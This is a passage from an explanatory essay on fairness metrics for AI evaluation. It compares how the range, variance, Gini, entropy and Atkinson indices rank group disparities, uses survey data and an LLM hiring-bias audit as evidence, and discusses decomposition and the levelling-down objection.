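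Aymeric and Magdalou collected results from five later studies of students, which used nearly the same questions. When the richest of five people gave one unit to the poorest, between 54 and 80 percent of students said that inequality had fallen. When the person in the middle gave one unit to the second poorest, only 33 to 58 percent said so. Between 10 and 26 percent answered every question as the principle requires.

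Aymeric and Magdalou then surveyed 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Each respondent compared lists of five incomes before and after a transfer of one unit. The table covers the 448 people who correctly answered all four test questions, which tested whether they recognised that equal incomes are less unequal than unequal ones.

| Transfer | Less unequal | Unchanged | More unequal |
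|---|---|---|---|
| From the richest to the poorest | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| From someone else to the poorest | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| From the richest to someone else | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Between two people in the middle | 39% | 42% | 18% |

The last row describes the difference between Models E and F, in which the second-best group gives to the second-worst. The most common answer is that inequality hasn't changed, and the range doesn't change either. In the other three rows the range falls, and most respondents say that inequality does too. But the survey doesn't show a widespread belief that transfers increase inequality. Aymeric and Magdalou write that up to 60 percent of respondents reject standard transfers, but across all 1,028 people only 20 percent of answers said that inequality had risen, while 42 percent said that it was unchanged, which the weak transfer principle permits.

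The same data also give some support for the Gini index. When Aymeric and Magdalou fitted the extended Gini to each of the 448 respondents, the median $\eta$ was 2.23 by one estimation method and 2.04 by another, close to the standard Gini's value of 2. But respondents varied widely, and most did not have views that matched the Gini. A quarter had a value below about 1.4, and a quarter had one above 6.31 or 5.05, depending on the method. Model A counts as more unequal than Model B when $\eta$ is above about 5.6, so roughly a quarter of respondents would reverse the Gini's ranking of the two models.

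Some of the apparent disagreement may be confusion. More than half of the full sample got at least one test question wrong. Even among those who got them all right, acceptance of transfers from richest to poorest rose with education, from 46 to 71 percent. When the survey described the transfers in words, 57 percent of those who found the questions clear accepted the ordinary transfer principle and 69 percent accepted the strictest version, a much smaller gap than when it used numbers. All these questions were about income, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how people would judge a language model's accuracy.

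An evaluator can show the scores of Models E and F to the people who will use the results and ask which model seems more unequal. If they choose F, the evaluator can use the variance, the Gini index or the entropy index, which all rank F as more unequal. If they see no difference, the range is enough. Some may find E worse because it leaves one group alone at the bottom. No statistic in the table of axioms ranks the models that way, so the evaluator would have to publish each group's score for those readers.

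## Which groups to compare and how to weight them

Two evaluators who use the same formula can still rank models differently if they make different choices about what to compare each group with, how much weight to give each group, whether it matters which group is ahead, and how finely to divide the users.

### Points of comparison

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found 26 measures of how a system's performance differs between groups, and 22 of them fit one of three patterns.

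| Pattern | What it compares | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Every group with every other group, averaged over the pairs | Do these groups differ from one another? |
| Background | Each group with a fixed background, such as all users or one privileged group | Does the model treat this group differently from users in general, or from the privileged group? |
| Multi-group | All the group scores at once, as in the range or the standard deviation | Does group membership make any difference? |

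The point of comparison can change which model looks more unequal. The figures below are the average sizes of the gaps for Models A and B, regardless of which side is ahead.

| Each group compared with | Model A | Model B | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.050 | 0.090 | B |
| Group 3 | 0.200 | 0.090 | A |
| The best group | 0.050 | 0.090 | B |
| The plain average | 0.064 | 0.086 | B |
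| Every other group, pair by pair | 0.080 | 0.108 | B |

Model A performs badly only for group 3, which scores 0.20 below each of the other four groups. In Model B, group 3 scores the same as groups 1 and 2 and differs only from groups 4 and 5.

Comparing each group with a reference group suits a question about one privileged group, as when Cyberey and colleagues compared other applicants with white men. But it leaves out gaps among the remaining groups. If the reference group scores 0.80 and two others score 0.90 and 0.70, each differs from it by 0.10, and the comparison omits the 0.20 gap between them. Comparing with the best group always includes the largest gap and doesn't require naming a privileged group, although the best group may differ from model to model.

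If the background is the average over all users, large groups pull it towards themselves. Let $w_k$ be group $k$'s share of users, $\mu$ the average over everyone and $\mu_{-k}$ the average over everyone outside the group. Then

$$y_k-\mu=(1-w_k)(y_k-\mu_{-k}).$$

Suppose a model scores 0.70 for a group with 80 percent of users and 0.90 for the rest. The overall average is 0.74, so the large group is 0.04 below it and the small group is 0.16 above it. The small group looks like the unusual one, although the large group gets worse service. Comparing each group with everyone else avoids this, because both gaps are then 0.20.

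Czarnowska and colleagues also found errors in how some measures average the gaps. Two influential measures add up every group's gap without dividing by the number of groups, so testing more groups tends to raise the result. Another adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. Its result is twice the average gap with five groups (ten pairs) and 4.5 times the average gap with ten groups (45 pairs). Correcting the divisors gave much lower values for the three models the researchers tested.

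A correct average can still understate a gap that affects only a few groups. One of the three models labelled place names, and its performance differed sharply between the richest countries and poorer ones. Averaging over six groups of countries made that gap look smaller, so Czarnowska and colleagues recommend publishing every group's result.

### Counting groups or counting people

The figures so far count every group equally. An evaluator can instead count every user equally by weighting each group by its share of users:

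$$\sigma_w^2=\sum_k w_k\,(y_k-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu=\sum_k w_k\,y_k.$$

This reverses the order of Models A and B on every statistic that uses all the groups.

| Statistic | A, groups equal | B, groups equal | A, users equal | B, users equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| Variance | 0.0064 | 0.0078 | 0.0064 | 0.0029 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.062 |
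| Gini index | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| Generalised entropy index ($\alpha=2$) | 0.0043 | 0.0058 | 0.0043 | 0.0019 |

Model B's two badly served groups make up two-fifths of the groups but have only a tenth of the users. Model A's figures are the same under either weighting because group 3 is one of five groups and has a fifth of the users. The range, the ratio and the worst-group score don't use weights, so they don't change.

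Counting users equally makes sense if the concern is how many people get worse service. If every group had the best-served group's success rate, Model A would give 4 fewer wrong answers per hundred requests and Model B would give 1.8 fewer.

The drawback of weighting by share of users is that small groups have little effect on the variance. If one group with a share $w$ of users scores $d$ below everyone else, the weighted variance is $w(1-w)d^2$. To produce the same variance as Model A, a group with 5 percent of users would have to score 0.37 below the others, and a group with 1 percent would have to score 0.80 below. An evaluator who wants to know whether any group is badly served should therefore weight groups equally or use the worst-group score.

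User weights also depend on who still uses the model. If half of group 3 stopped using Model A because of its wrong answers, the weighted variance would fall from 0.0064 to 0.0040 without any change to the model. Weighting groups by their share of the population that the model is meant to serve avoids this problem.

Speicher and colleagues criticise earlier fairness measures for leaving out group sizes. In their example, one group contains 70 percent of the people and the other contains 30 percent. One classifier wrongly labels 80 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller group, and a second classifier has these rates reversed. The difference between the rates is 0.20 for both classifiers, but the between-group entropy index is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

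Group size affects the comparison here only through the average. The weighted variance is 0.0084 for both classifiers, but the average share of correct labels is 0.26 for the first and 0.34 for the second. The index divides the variance by the square of this average, so it is higher for the first classifier. If an evaluator computed the index on error rates instead, it would be lower for the first classifier (0.008) than for the second (0.010).

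### When the gap changes direction

When groups count equally, the range, the variance and the Gini index all satisfy anonymity, meaning that swapping two groups' scores doesn't change the result. They therefore can't show which group is ahead. Weighting groups by their number of users preserves anonymity between people but not between groups. If Model A's low score belonged to group 1 instead of group 3, its weighted variance would rise from 0.0064 to 0.0096.

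A recent audit of hiring decisions shows how much an unsigned statistic can leave out. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone screen. Seven of the models appear below. A positive gap means that White names got more callbacks.

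| Model | Release | Racial gap, percentage points | 95% interval | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 11.7% |
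| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four had no clear gap, though two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 explain the reversal, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they can't show that other models of that time favoured White applicants.

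The range is the size of the gap without its sign, so it doesn't show which group a model favours. Across the three OpenAI models with "GPT" and a version number in their names, the gap had switched to favouring Black names by 2024, before it shrank to almost nothing. The range fell from 2.12 to 0.61 to 0.14, which looks like steady progress towards equality because the switch is hidden. By the range, Llama 3.1 8B is the least fair of the fourteen models and GPT-3.5-turbo is second. Someone who only wants to know whether a model disadvantages Black applicants would find a clear problem only in GPT-3.5-turbo.

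Gao and colleagues argue that a gap in either direction is unfair, because a hiring screener should treat applicants equally regardless of race or gender. An applicant who loses an interview because of their name has the same complaint whichever group the name suggests. Treating gaps in both directions the same way also means the evaluator doesn't have to decide which groups are disadvantaged, which is hard when there are many groups or the answer varies by country.

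The argument against this is that applicants face other gatekeepers too. Gao and colleagues compare their results with a field experiment at 108 large US companies, where employers contacted applicants with White names 1.6 percentage points more often. Suppose half of all employers behave like those companies and the other half use a model. The average gap across employers is then 1.86 points in favour of White applicants if the model is GPT-3.5-turbo, and zero if it is GLM-5.1. The range of GLM-5.1's callback rates is still 1.60 points, even though the model cancels the other employers' gap instead of adding to it.

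Even if biases in opposite directions cancel out on average, a White applicant whom GLM-5.1 rejects because of a name doesn't get an interview somewhere else in return. Someone who thinks the unfairness lies in each decision should therefore use an unsigned statistic, which counts both directions alike. Someone who thinks it lies in a group's overall chances needs a signed statistic and some evidence about how other institutions treat the group.

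Signed gaps can also mislead, because opposite errors cancel. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss-120b both have a gap of −0.16, but changing the name changed GPT-oss-120b's decision about three times as often as Llama's. Some of those changes may be due to particular names rather than race. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a more systematic pattern, in which models favoured non-White candidates when a job posting used inclusive language and penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. A signed average over both kinds of posting could be close to zero even though the decisions are unfair for each kind. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating a separate signed gap for each kind of posting.

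An evaluator can also drop anonymity on purpose by multiplying one group's contribution by a constant. If group 3 already gets poor service elsewhere, the evaluator might count its squared deviation twice. With groups otherwise weighted equally, the sum of squared deviations would then be 0.0576 for Model A and 0.0441 for Model B, which reverses their order on the plain variance. Any constant above about 1.34 would reverse the order, so the evaluator should choose the constant before seeing the scores and explain the choice.

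### Splitting inequality into two parts

Group scores are averages, so they leave out differences between people in the same group. Some statistics can measure both kinds of difference at once. Let $b_i$ be the outcome for person $i$, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If person $i$ belongs to group $k$, then

$$b_i-\mu=(b_i-y_k)+(y_k-\mu).$$

Squaring both sides gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term adds up to zero over each group, because the deviations $b_i-y_k$ from a group's own average cancel. Averaging over all $n$ people therefore gives

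$$\frac1n\sum_i(b_i-\mu)^2=\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k^2+\sum_k w_k\,(y_k-\mu)^2,$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance within group $k$. The last sum is the user-weighted variance from above. It is also the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's average, an interpretation that *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) uses to measure how evenly a system gives exposure to providers.

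When answers are scored as right or wrong, the variance within a group is $y_k(1-y_k)$ and the total variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$. If each user sends one request, the variance for each of the four models splits as follows.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 0.0064 | 0.0029 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Within groups | 0.1140 | 0.1087 | 0.2400 | 0.0127 |
| Total | 0.1204 | 0.1116 | 0.2400 | 0.0128 |
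| Between-group share | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.7% |

The between-group share is the square of the normalised standard deviation, calculated with user weights.

The generalised entropy index splits in a similar way. For the people in group $k$, dividing by the overall average is the same as dividing by the group's average and then multiplying by $y_k/\mu$:

$$\sum_{i\in k}\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}=\left(\frac{y_k}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}\sum_{i\in k}\left(\frac{b_i}{y_k}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

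The last sum equals $n_k\,[1+\alpha(\alpha-1)E_k]$, where $n_k$ is the number of people in the group and $E_k$ is the group's own index. Substituting this into the formula for the whole population gives

$$E=\sum_k w_k\left(\frac{y_k}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}E_k+\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_k w_k\left[\left(\frac{y_k}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}-1\right].$$

The first part is inequality within groups and the second is inequality between them. The weight on each $E_k$ is the group's share of people when $\alpha=0$ and its share of the total score when $\alpha=1$. For other values of $\alpha$, the weights generally don't add up to 1.

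### Which indices allow the split

Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, worked out every index that splits exactly for any division into groups. As Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, restates the result, an anonymous index that is zero at equality must have the form

$$I=\frac{1}{\theta(\mu,n)}\sum_i\big[f(b_i)-f(\mu)\big],$$

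where $f$ curves upwards and $\theta$ is a scaling factor that depends only on the average and the number of people. For the variance, $f(b)=b^2$ and $\theta=n$. Scale invariance then restricts $f$ to a power of $b$, $-\ln b$ or $b\ln b$, and with the replication principle this leaves only the generalised entropy family, up to a constant multiple.

Speicher and colleagues omit the decomposability condition from their one-line summary of the theorem, but the claim is false without it. For example, the PQ index that Sheng and colleagues use is smooth, scale invariant and unaffected by replication, but it doesn't belong to the entropy family.

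Relaxing the requirement that inequality within and between groups add up exactly to the total gives little extra choice of index. *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) requires only that total inequality can be calculated from each group's size, average and inequality. The indices that meet this condition are transformations of those that split exactly. One example is the coefficient of variation, whose square is twice the entropy index at $\alpha=2$. Bosmans and Cowell (2009), in *The class of absolute decomposable inequality measures*, characterise the absolute indices, which include the variance. Foster and Shneyerov (1999), in *A general class of additively decomposable inequality measures*, get a larger class, including the variance of logarithms, by allowing averages other than the arithmetic mean to represent each group.

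The Gini index doesn't split fully into between-group and within-group parts. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the index equals the share of wrong answers, which is 0.140 for Model A. Differences between groups contribute 0.037, and differences within groups contribute 0.036. The remaining 0.066, almost half the total, arises because the groups overlap, since some users in group 3 get right answers while some users in better-served groups get wrong ones.

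A wrong split can give a misleading answer without any warning. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (Komarova, 2026) examines the method of subtracting the within-group part from the total and calling the remainder inequality between groups. With the coefficient of variation and population weights, the remainder can be negative. For Model A it is 0.006, while the coefficient of variation calculated directly from the group scores is 0.093. An evaluator whose software reports the coefficient of variation should square it before splitting it.

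### The first use on algorithms

Speicher and colleagues appear to have been the first to apply this split to algorithmic fairness. They gave each person a benefit

$$b_i=\hat y_i-y_i+1,$$

where $y_i$ is the label that the person deserves, $\hat y_i$ is the label that the classifier assigns, and 1 is the better label. Someone who gets the deserved label has a benefit of 1. Someone who gets the better label undeservedly has 2, and someone who is wrongly denied it has 0. The researchers then applied the entropy index at $\alpha=2$ to these benefits.

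The experiments used classifiers to predict whether 44,434 people in the Adult income data earn more than $50,000 a year, and whether 5,786 criminal defendants in the COMPAS data will commit another crime within two years. The groups were combinations of gender and race. Inequality between groups was a tiny part of the total. For one classifier on the COMPAS data, it never rose above about 0.01, while total inequality reached almost 0.6.

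The researchers next trained a series of classifiers on the COMPAS data with increasingly strict limits on the difference in false negative rates between White and non-White defendants. As inequality between the groups fell, inequality among White defendants rose almost continuously. Over part of the range, total inequality rose too.

Speicher and colleagues also prove that if a classifier has less inequality between groups than the one with the lowest total inequality at the same accuracy, it must have more inequality within groups. Otherwise, its total would be even lower. This result only covers comparisons with the classifier that has the lowest total, so it doesn't imply that a developer who narrows a group gap in an ordinary model will increase inequality within groups.

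With some benefit functions, the between-group part of inequality can be 0 even when groups differ in accuracy. In the paper's example of ten people, the second classifier is wrong about both members of the first group, giving one an undeserved advantage and denying the other a deserved one. Their benefits of 2 and 0 average 1, the same as if both labels had been right. All three groups average 1, so inequality between groups is 0, although the groups' accuracy is 0.00, 0.50 and 0.50. The first classifier has lower total inequality than the second, but its between-group part is 0.025. An evaluator who wants group differences in accuracy to appear in the between-group part should give both kinds of error the same benefit.

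### Dividing groups more finely

Dividing users by race and gender together, instead of by race alone, can only raise the between-group part or leave it unchanged. Suppose an evaluator splits a group with share $w$ and score $y$ into two subgroups with shares $w'$ and $w''$ and scores $y'$ and $y''$. Then

$$w'(y'-\mu)^2+w''(y''-\mu)^2=w(y-\mu)^2+\frac{w'w''}{w}(y'-y'')^2.$$

The extra term is never negative, and it is zero only if the subgroups score the same. If half of group 1 in Model A scored 0.98 and the other half 0.82, the between-group part would rise from 0.0064 to 0.0090, and its share of the total from 5.3 to 7.4 percent. The same holds for the entropy index, because $f$ curves upwards. If the evaluator split the groups until each person was in a separate one, the between-group share would be 100 percent.

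Speicher and colleagues found this pattern when they combined gender, race and age in the COMPAS data. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) found a similar one in film, job and music recommendations from the language model GLM-4-9B. Differences between groups generally grew as the researchers combined more attributes, while differences within groups stayed about the same. Part of the growth may be due to chance, since half of the 36 groups in the job data had seven users or fewer.

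When groups count equally, splitting a group can also lower the variance. If the evaluator splits group 1 in Model A into two halves that both score 0.90, the unweighted variance falls from 0.0064 to 0.0056. Splitting group 3 instead, into two halves that both score 0.70, raises the variance to 0.0089. Neither split changes the service anyone receives, and the user-weighted variance stays at 0.0064. An evaluator who counts groups equally therefore needs to fix the list of groups before seeing the scores.

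The replication principle doesn't prevent this, because it only covers copying every group the same number of times. The variance with $K-1$ in the denominator violates even this principle, because copying the list $m$ times multiplies the sum of squared deviations by $m$ but the divisor by more than $m$. The average gap over distinct pairs also violates it, falling from 0.080 to 0.071 when the evaluator splits each of Model A's five groups into identical halves. The $K-1$ divisor is meant for estimating the variance of a larger set from a random sample, so it doesn't suit an evaluator who has scores for every group of interest.

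To compare tests with different groups, Mistiaen, Ozler and colleagues propose in *Re-interpreting sub-group inequality decompositions* dividing the between-group part by the largest value it could have with the same number and sizes of groups. Model A's between-group part would be largest, at 0.0884, if its wrong answers filled groups 4 and 5 first and the rest fell in group 3. Its actual value is 7.2 percent of that maximum, and Model B's is 3.3 percent of its own maximum.

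### What a small share can hide

Group differences can matter even when the between-group share is only 5 percent. Kanbur (2003), in *The Policy Significance of Inequality Decompositions*, questions whether a small share in income data means that groups matter little. The World Bank's handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* cautions that society may give the between-group part much more weight than its size suggests. People may object more strongly to a difference that follows race or gender than to a larger one that doesn't.

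The between-group share can also be small because the disadvantaged group is small. Suppose a model answers 50 percent of requests correctly for a group that makes up 1 percent of users, and 95 percent for everyone else. The group's error rate is ten times that of other users, but the between-group share is just 3.9 percent.

The share also depends on the index. Model A's share is 5.3 percent with the variance or with the entropy index at $\alpha=2$. With the Theil index, it is 3.0 percent if the evaluator counts successes and 6.8 percent if failures.

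The number of requests per user can matter even more. With one request each, users in the same group get different outcomes even if the model is equally likely to answer any of them correctly. Much of the apparent inequality within groups may therefore be luck, which averages out as users send more requests. Suppose every user in a group has the same chance of a right answer on each request, and the evaluator averages each user's results over 100 requests. The variance within Model A's groups falls from 0.1140 to 0.0011, while the variance between them stays at 0.0064. The between-group share of total variance rises from 5.3 to 85 percent, although the model and its group scores are the same.

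## Whether making every group worse off can count as progress

Model C answers 60 percent of every group's requests correctly, so every disparity statistic in the worked example shows perfect equality. Yet all five groups would get more correct answers from Model A, B or D. If a developer replaced Model A with Model C, the range would fall from 0.20 to 0, but group 3 would get 10 more wrong answers per hundred requests and every other group would get 30 more.

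Philosophers call it levelling down when a disparity shrinks because better-served groups lose and nobody gains. A statistic that is zero whenever all scores are equal can't detect levelling down, because it gives Model C the same value as a model that scores 0.99 for everyone.

### The levelling-down objection

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) raises an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, ending an inequality is always a change for the better in one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would then be good in one way, even though it would benefit no blind person. Egalitarians don't recommend this, since nearly all of them also care about how well people's lives go, but the objection is that they must still see something good in it.

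Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the objection to algorithms. They argue that most research in the field treats fairness as shrinking the gaps between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible, and that many methods do this by making some or all groups worse off. A system that gives nobody a positive decision has equal rates of positive decisions across groups. A cancer screening system can equalise its detection rates by missing more cancers in the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default" because developers adopt it by choosing a formula, without arguing for it.

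### Can equality matter when it helps no one?

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion that Parfit finds hard to believe. In a passage Parfit quotes, Temkin says that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is. He still says that nobody should be blinded, because "Equality is not all that matters." On this pluralist view, Model C is better than Model A in one respect but worse overall.

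Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory can be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome, even if its overall verdicts are right. But the earlier lecture does not go as far as calling the objection decisive. The objection is tempting because it seems that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. Temkin's counterexample to this claim is that it seems bad if the worst murderers live better lives than saints, even if this is bad for none of them.

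Other egalitarians avoid the objection because they think inequality is wrong only when someone treats people unfairly. They can demand that a developer raise group 3 to the level of the others without seeing any merit in lowering the others. This view suits language models fairly well, because a developer chooses which model to release, whereas nobody chose who would be born blind.

Someone who thinks that equality has value of its own will want to see the disparity as a separate figure, while anyone who doesn't can judge models by how well they perform for each group.

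Lower scores for everyone also don't always mean everyone is worse off. Suppose all five groups use the model to write applications for the same jobs. Under Model A, group 3's applications are worse than its rivals', while under Model C all the groups' applications are equally mediocre. Group 3 might get more jobs under Model C, although its score has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. If it does, the objection doesn't apply, because someone gains. An evaluator who relies on this argument needs evidence that the groups compete, and the argument would not work for medical questions.

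### Judging a model by its worst-served group

The worst-group score ranks D best (0.95), then B (0.71), A (0.70) and C (0.60). It reflects the maximin view that the best option is the one whose worst-off group does best. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), a study of how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered inputs, bases its worst-class score on this idea and attributes it to the philosopher John Rawls. But Parfit notes that Rawls meant the principle for the basic structure of society, alongside equal liberty and equality of opportunity, so applying it to accuracy scores needs a separate defence.

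Making better-served groups worse off cannot raise the worst-group score, but it may leave it unchanged. If Model A's four better-served groups all fell from 0.90 to 0.70, the worst-group score would stay at 0.70 and the range would drop to 0, so an evaluator who published only those two figures would report an improvement.

Rawls's own writing is unclear about such cases. Parfit finds three answers in it to whether an outcome is better when some people gain and the worst-off neither gain nor lose: it is worse, it is neither better nor worse, or it is better. The plain worst-group score matches the second answer. Parfit thinks Rawls meant the third, which matches the rule that compares the second-worst groups when the worst ones tie. Under that rule, the fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would count as a loss.

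Both versions rank Model B above Model A, although A is better for four of the five groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a less extreme use of the same information, in which every group must meet a minimum rate. With a minimum of 0.70, Model C fails and the other three pass, so the evaluator can choose among them on other grounds.

### Giving extra weight to low scores

Parfit's alternative to egalitarianism is the Priority View, on which "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The importance of a benefit depends on how badly off its recipients are, not on whether others are better off. Parfit compares them to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. On this view, Model C is in no way better than Model A.

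The Priority View also avoids a problem with Dalton's argument for the transfer principle, which assumed that a gain is worth more to people who have less. On this view, a right answer can matter more morally when it goes to a user in a badly served group, even if it benefits that user no more than it would any other.

To turn this into a formula, suppose that the value of a list of scores is the average of $u(y_k)$, where $u$ rises with the score but ever more slowly. The equally distributed equivalent is the score $z$ that would be just as good if every group had it:

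$$u(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k u(y_k).$$

If doubling every score is also to double $z$, then $u$ must be a logarithm or a power function, which we can write as $u(y)=y^{1-\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the aversion to inequality. Solving for $z$ gives

$$z_\varepsilon=\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k y_k^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)},$$

with the geometric mean at $\varepsilon=1$. The Atkinson index is the share of the average score that is lost to inequality:

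$$I_\varepsilon=1-\frac{z_\varepsilon}{\bar y}.$$

At an aversion of 2, Model A's equivalent is $5/(4/0.90+1/0.70)=0.851$, so Model A is as good as a model that scores 0.851 for every group. Its Atkinson index is 0.010.

| Equally distributed equivalent | Model D | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion 0 (plain average) | 0.978 | 0.860 | 0.818 | 0.600 |
| Aversion 2 | 0.978 | 0.851 | 0.808 | 0.600 |
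| Aversion 10 | 0.977 | 0.805 | 0.771 | 0.600 |
| Aversion 100 | 0.964 | 0.711 | 0.717 | 0.600 |
| No upper limit (worst-group score) | 0.950 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.600 |

Model C comes last in every row. Lowering any group's score lowers the equivalent, so levelling down can't improve it at any finite level of inequality aversion. The Atkinson index on its own doesn't have this advantage, because it is 0 for Model C, like the other disparity statistics. An evaluator who holds the Priority View should therefore publish the equivalent.

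Model B overtakes Model A somewhere between an aversion of 10 and 100. Writing $n$ for $\varepsilon-1$, the two equivalents are the same when

$$4(0.90)^{-n}+0.70^{-n}=3(0.89)^{-n}+2(0.71)^{-n}.$$

When $n$ is large, the lowest scores dominate each side, which leaves $0.70^{-n}\approx 2(0.71)^{-n}$. Then $n\approx\ln 2/\ln(0.71/0.70)=48.9$, so the crossover is at an aversion of about 49.9. A small gain for a group at 0.70 counts $(0.90/0.70)^\varepsilon$ times as much as the same gain for a group at 0.90. This ratio is 1.65 at an aversion of 2 and about 280,000 at the crossover. Someone who prefers Model B because of its worst-group score is in effect accepting a weight of that size.

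Model A is more unequal than Model B by the Atkinson index once the aversion parameter exceeds about 7. But A is still the better model until the parameter reaches 49.9, because its average is higher.

As with the entropy index, moderate settings have little effect on scores this close together. In an income example from *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, raising the aversion from 1 to 2 to 3 raises the loss from 16.2 to 31.7 to 42.7 percent, while Model A's loss rises only from 0.5 to 1.0 to 1.6 percent. Whether we count groups or users matters more. If every user counts equally, Model B's equivalent at an aversion of 2 is 0.868, already above Model A's 0.851.

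The equivalent also gives priority to the groups the model serves worst, who may not be the people who are worst off. Parfit's main version of the view is about people's lives as a whole, so if group 3 consists of wealthy professionals and group 4 of people with little other access to advice, an evaluator who holds that view would have to give group 4 extra weight directly.

In *Equality, priority or what?*, Temkin (2003) argues that priority is no substitute for equality. A user who gets worse answers because of their race may object to the difference itself, and the equivalent has no separate term for that objection.

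### Keeping disparity and performance as two numbers

A pluralist can publish a disparity statistic next to the average score and discard a model only if another beats it on both. Model D has a smaller range and a higher average than A and B, so both are discarded. Model C is kept because its range is 0, and no model can have a smaller one. Without D, a pluralist using the range would keep A, B and C, but one using the variance would discard B because A beats it on both measures.

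The rule therefore discards a perfectly equal model only if another equal model does better. This is consistent with pluralism, since pluralists agree that C is better in one respect, but somebody still has to decide how much performance to give up for equality. Parfit admits that pluralists have no principled way to decide this.

Wei shows how easily case-by-case judgments go in a circle. Given the outcomes (5, 9), (6, 6) and (6, 7) for two people, someone might prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and the total is higher. A fixed formula prevents this. Shah and colleagues use one that subtracts a multiple of the range from the average:

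$$\bar y-\lambda\,(\max_k y_k-\min_k y_k).$$

With $\lambda=0.4$, Wei's three outcomes get 5.4, 6.0 and 6.1, so the circle disappears.

The size of $\lambda$ determines whether levelling down raises the formula's result. If one group scores above all the others and loses a small amount $h$, the average falls by $h/K$ and the range by $h$, so the result rises whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $1/K$, which is 0.2 for five groups. When $\lambda$ is above 1.3, Model C ranks above both A and B.

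Parfit distinguishes moderate egalitarians, who never prefer levelling down overall, from strong ones, who sometimes do. Moderates would rather have half the population at 100 and half at 200 than everyone at 100, since nobody is worse off than under equality. But they may prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the average is 35 points lower. The formula gives both of these rankings when $\lambda$ is 0.4, with values of 110 for the 100/200 split, 100 for equality and 83 for the 70/200 split. When $\lambda$ is 0.6, the 100/200 split falls to 90, so the formula ranks it below equality, as a strong egalitarian would.

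Comparing models group by group doesn't require a multiplier. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) requires that no group do worse than it did under a baseline model. Model C fails this test whichever of the other three is the baseline. The drawback is that the rule favors the baseline. For example, it forbids going from Model F to Model E because one group does worse, although the change is an improvement under the transfer principle.

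### What bias mitigation has done to group scores

Tan and colleagues tested the no-harm rule on image classifiers, with two groups in each of seven datasets. GapReg, one of the methods they tested, penalizes differences between groups during training. On five of the seven datasets, it left both groups worse off than ordinary, well-tuned training did. RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and was not designed to reduce bias, improved results for both groups on all seven datasets by their count. But the gap between the groups grew on five, in some cases by less than a tenth of a point.

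The results for HAM10000 show how misleading the gap can be. The classifiers had to sort this set of skin images into malignant and benign. The groups are younger and older patients, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training method | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.67 | 88.78 | 4.11 |
| GapReg | 82.57 | 85.64 | 3.07 |
| RandAugment | 84.67 | 89.66 | 4.99 |

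GapReg has the smallest gap of the three and RandAugment the largest, but GapReg also has the worst scores for both groups.

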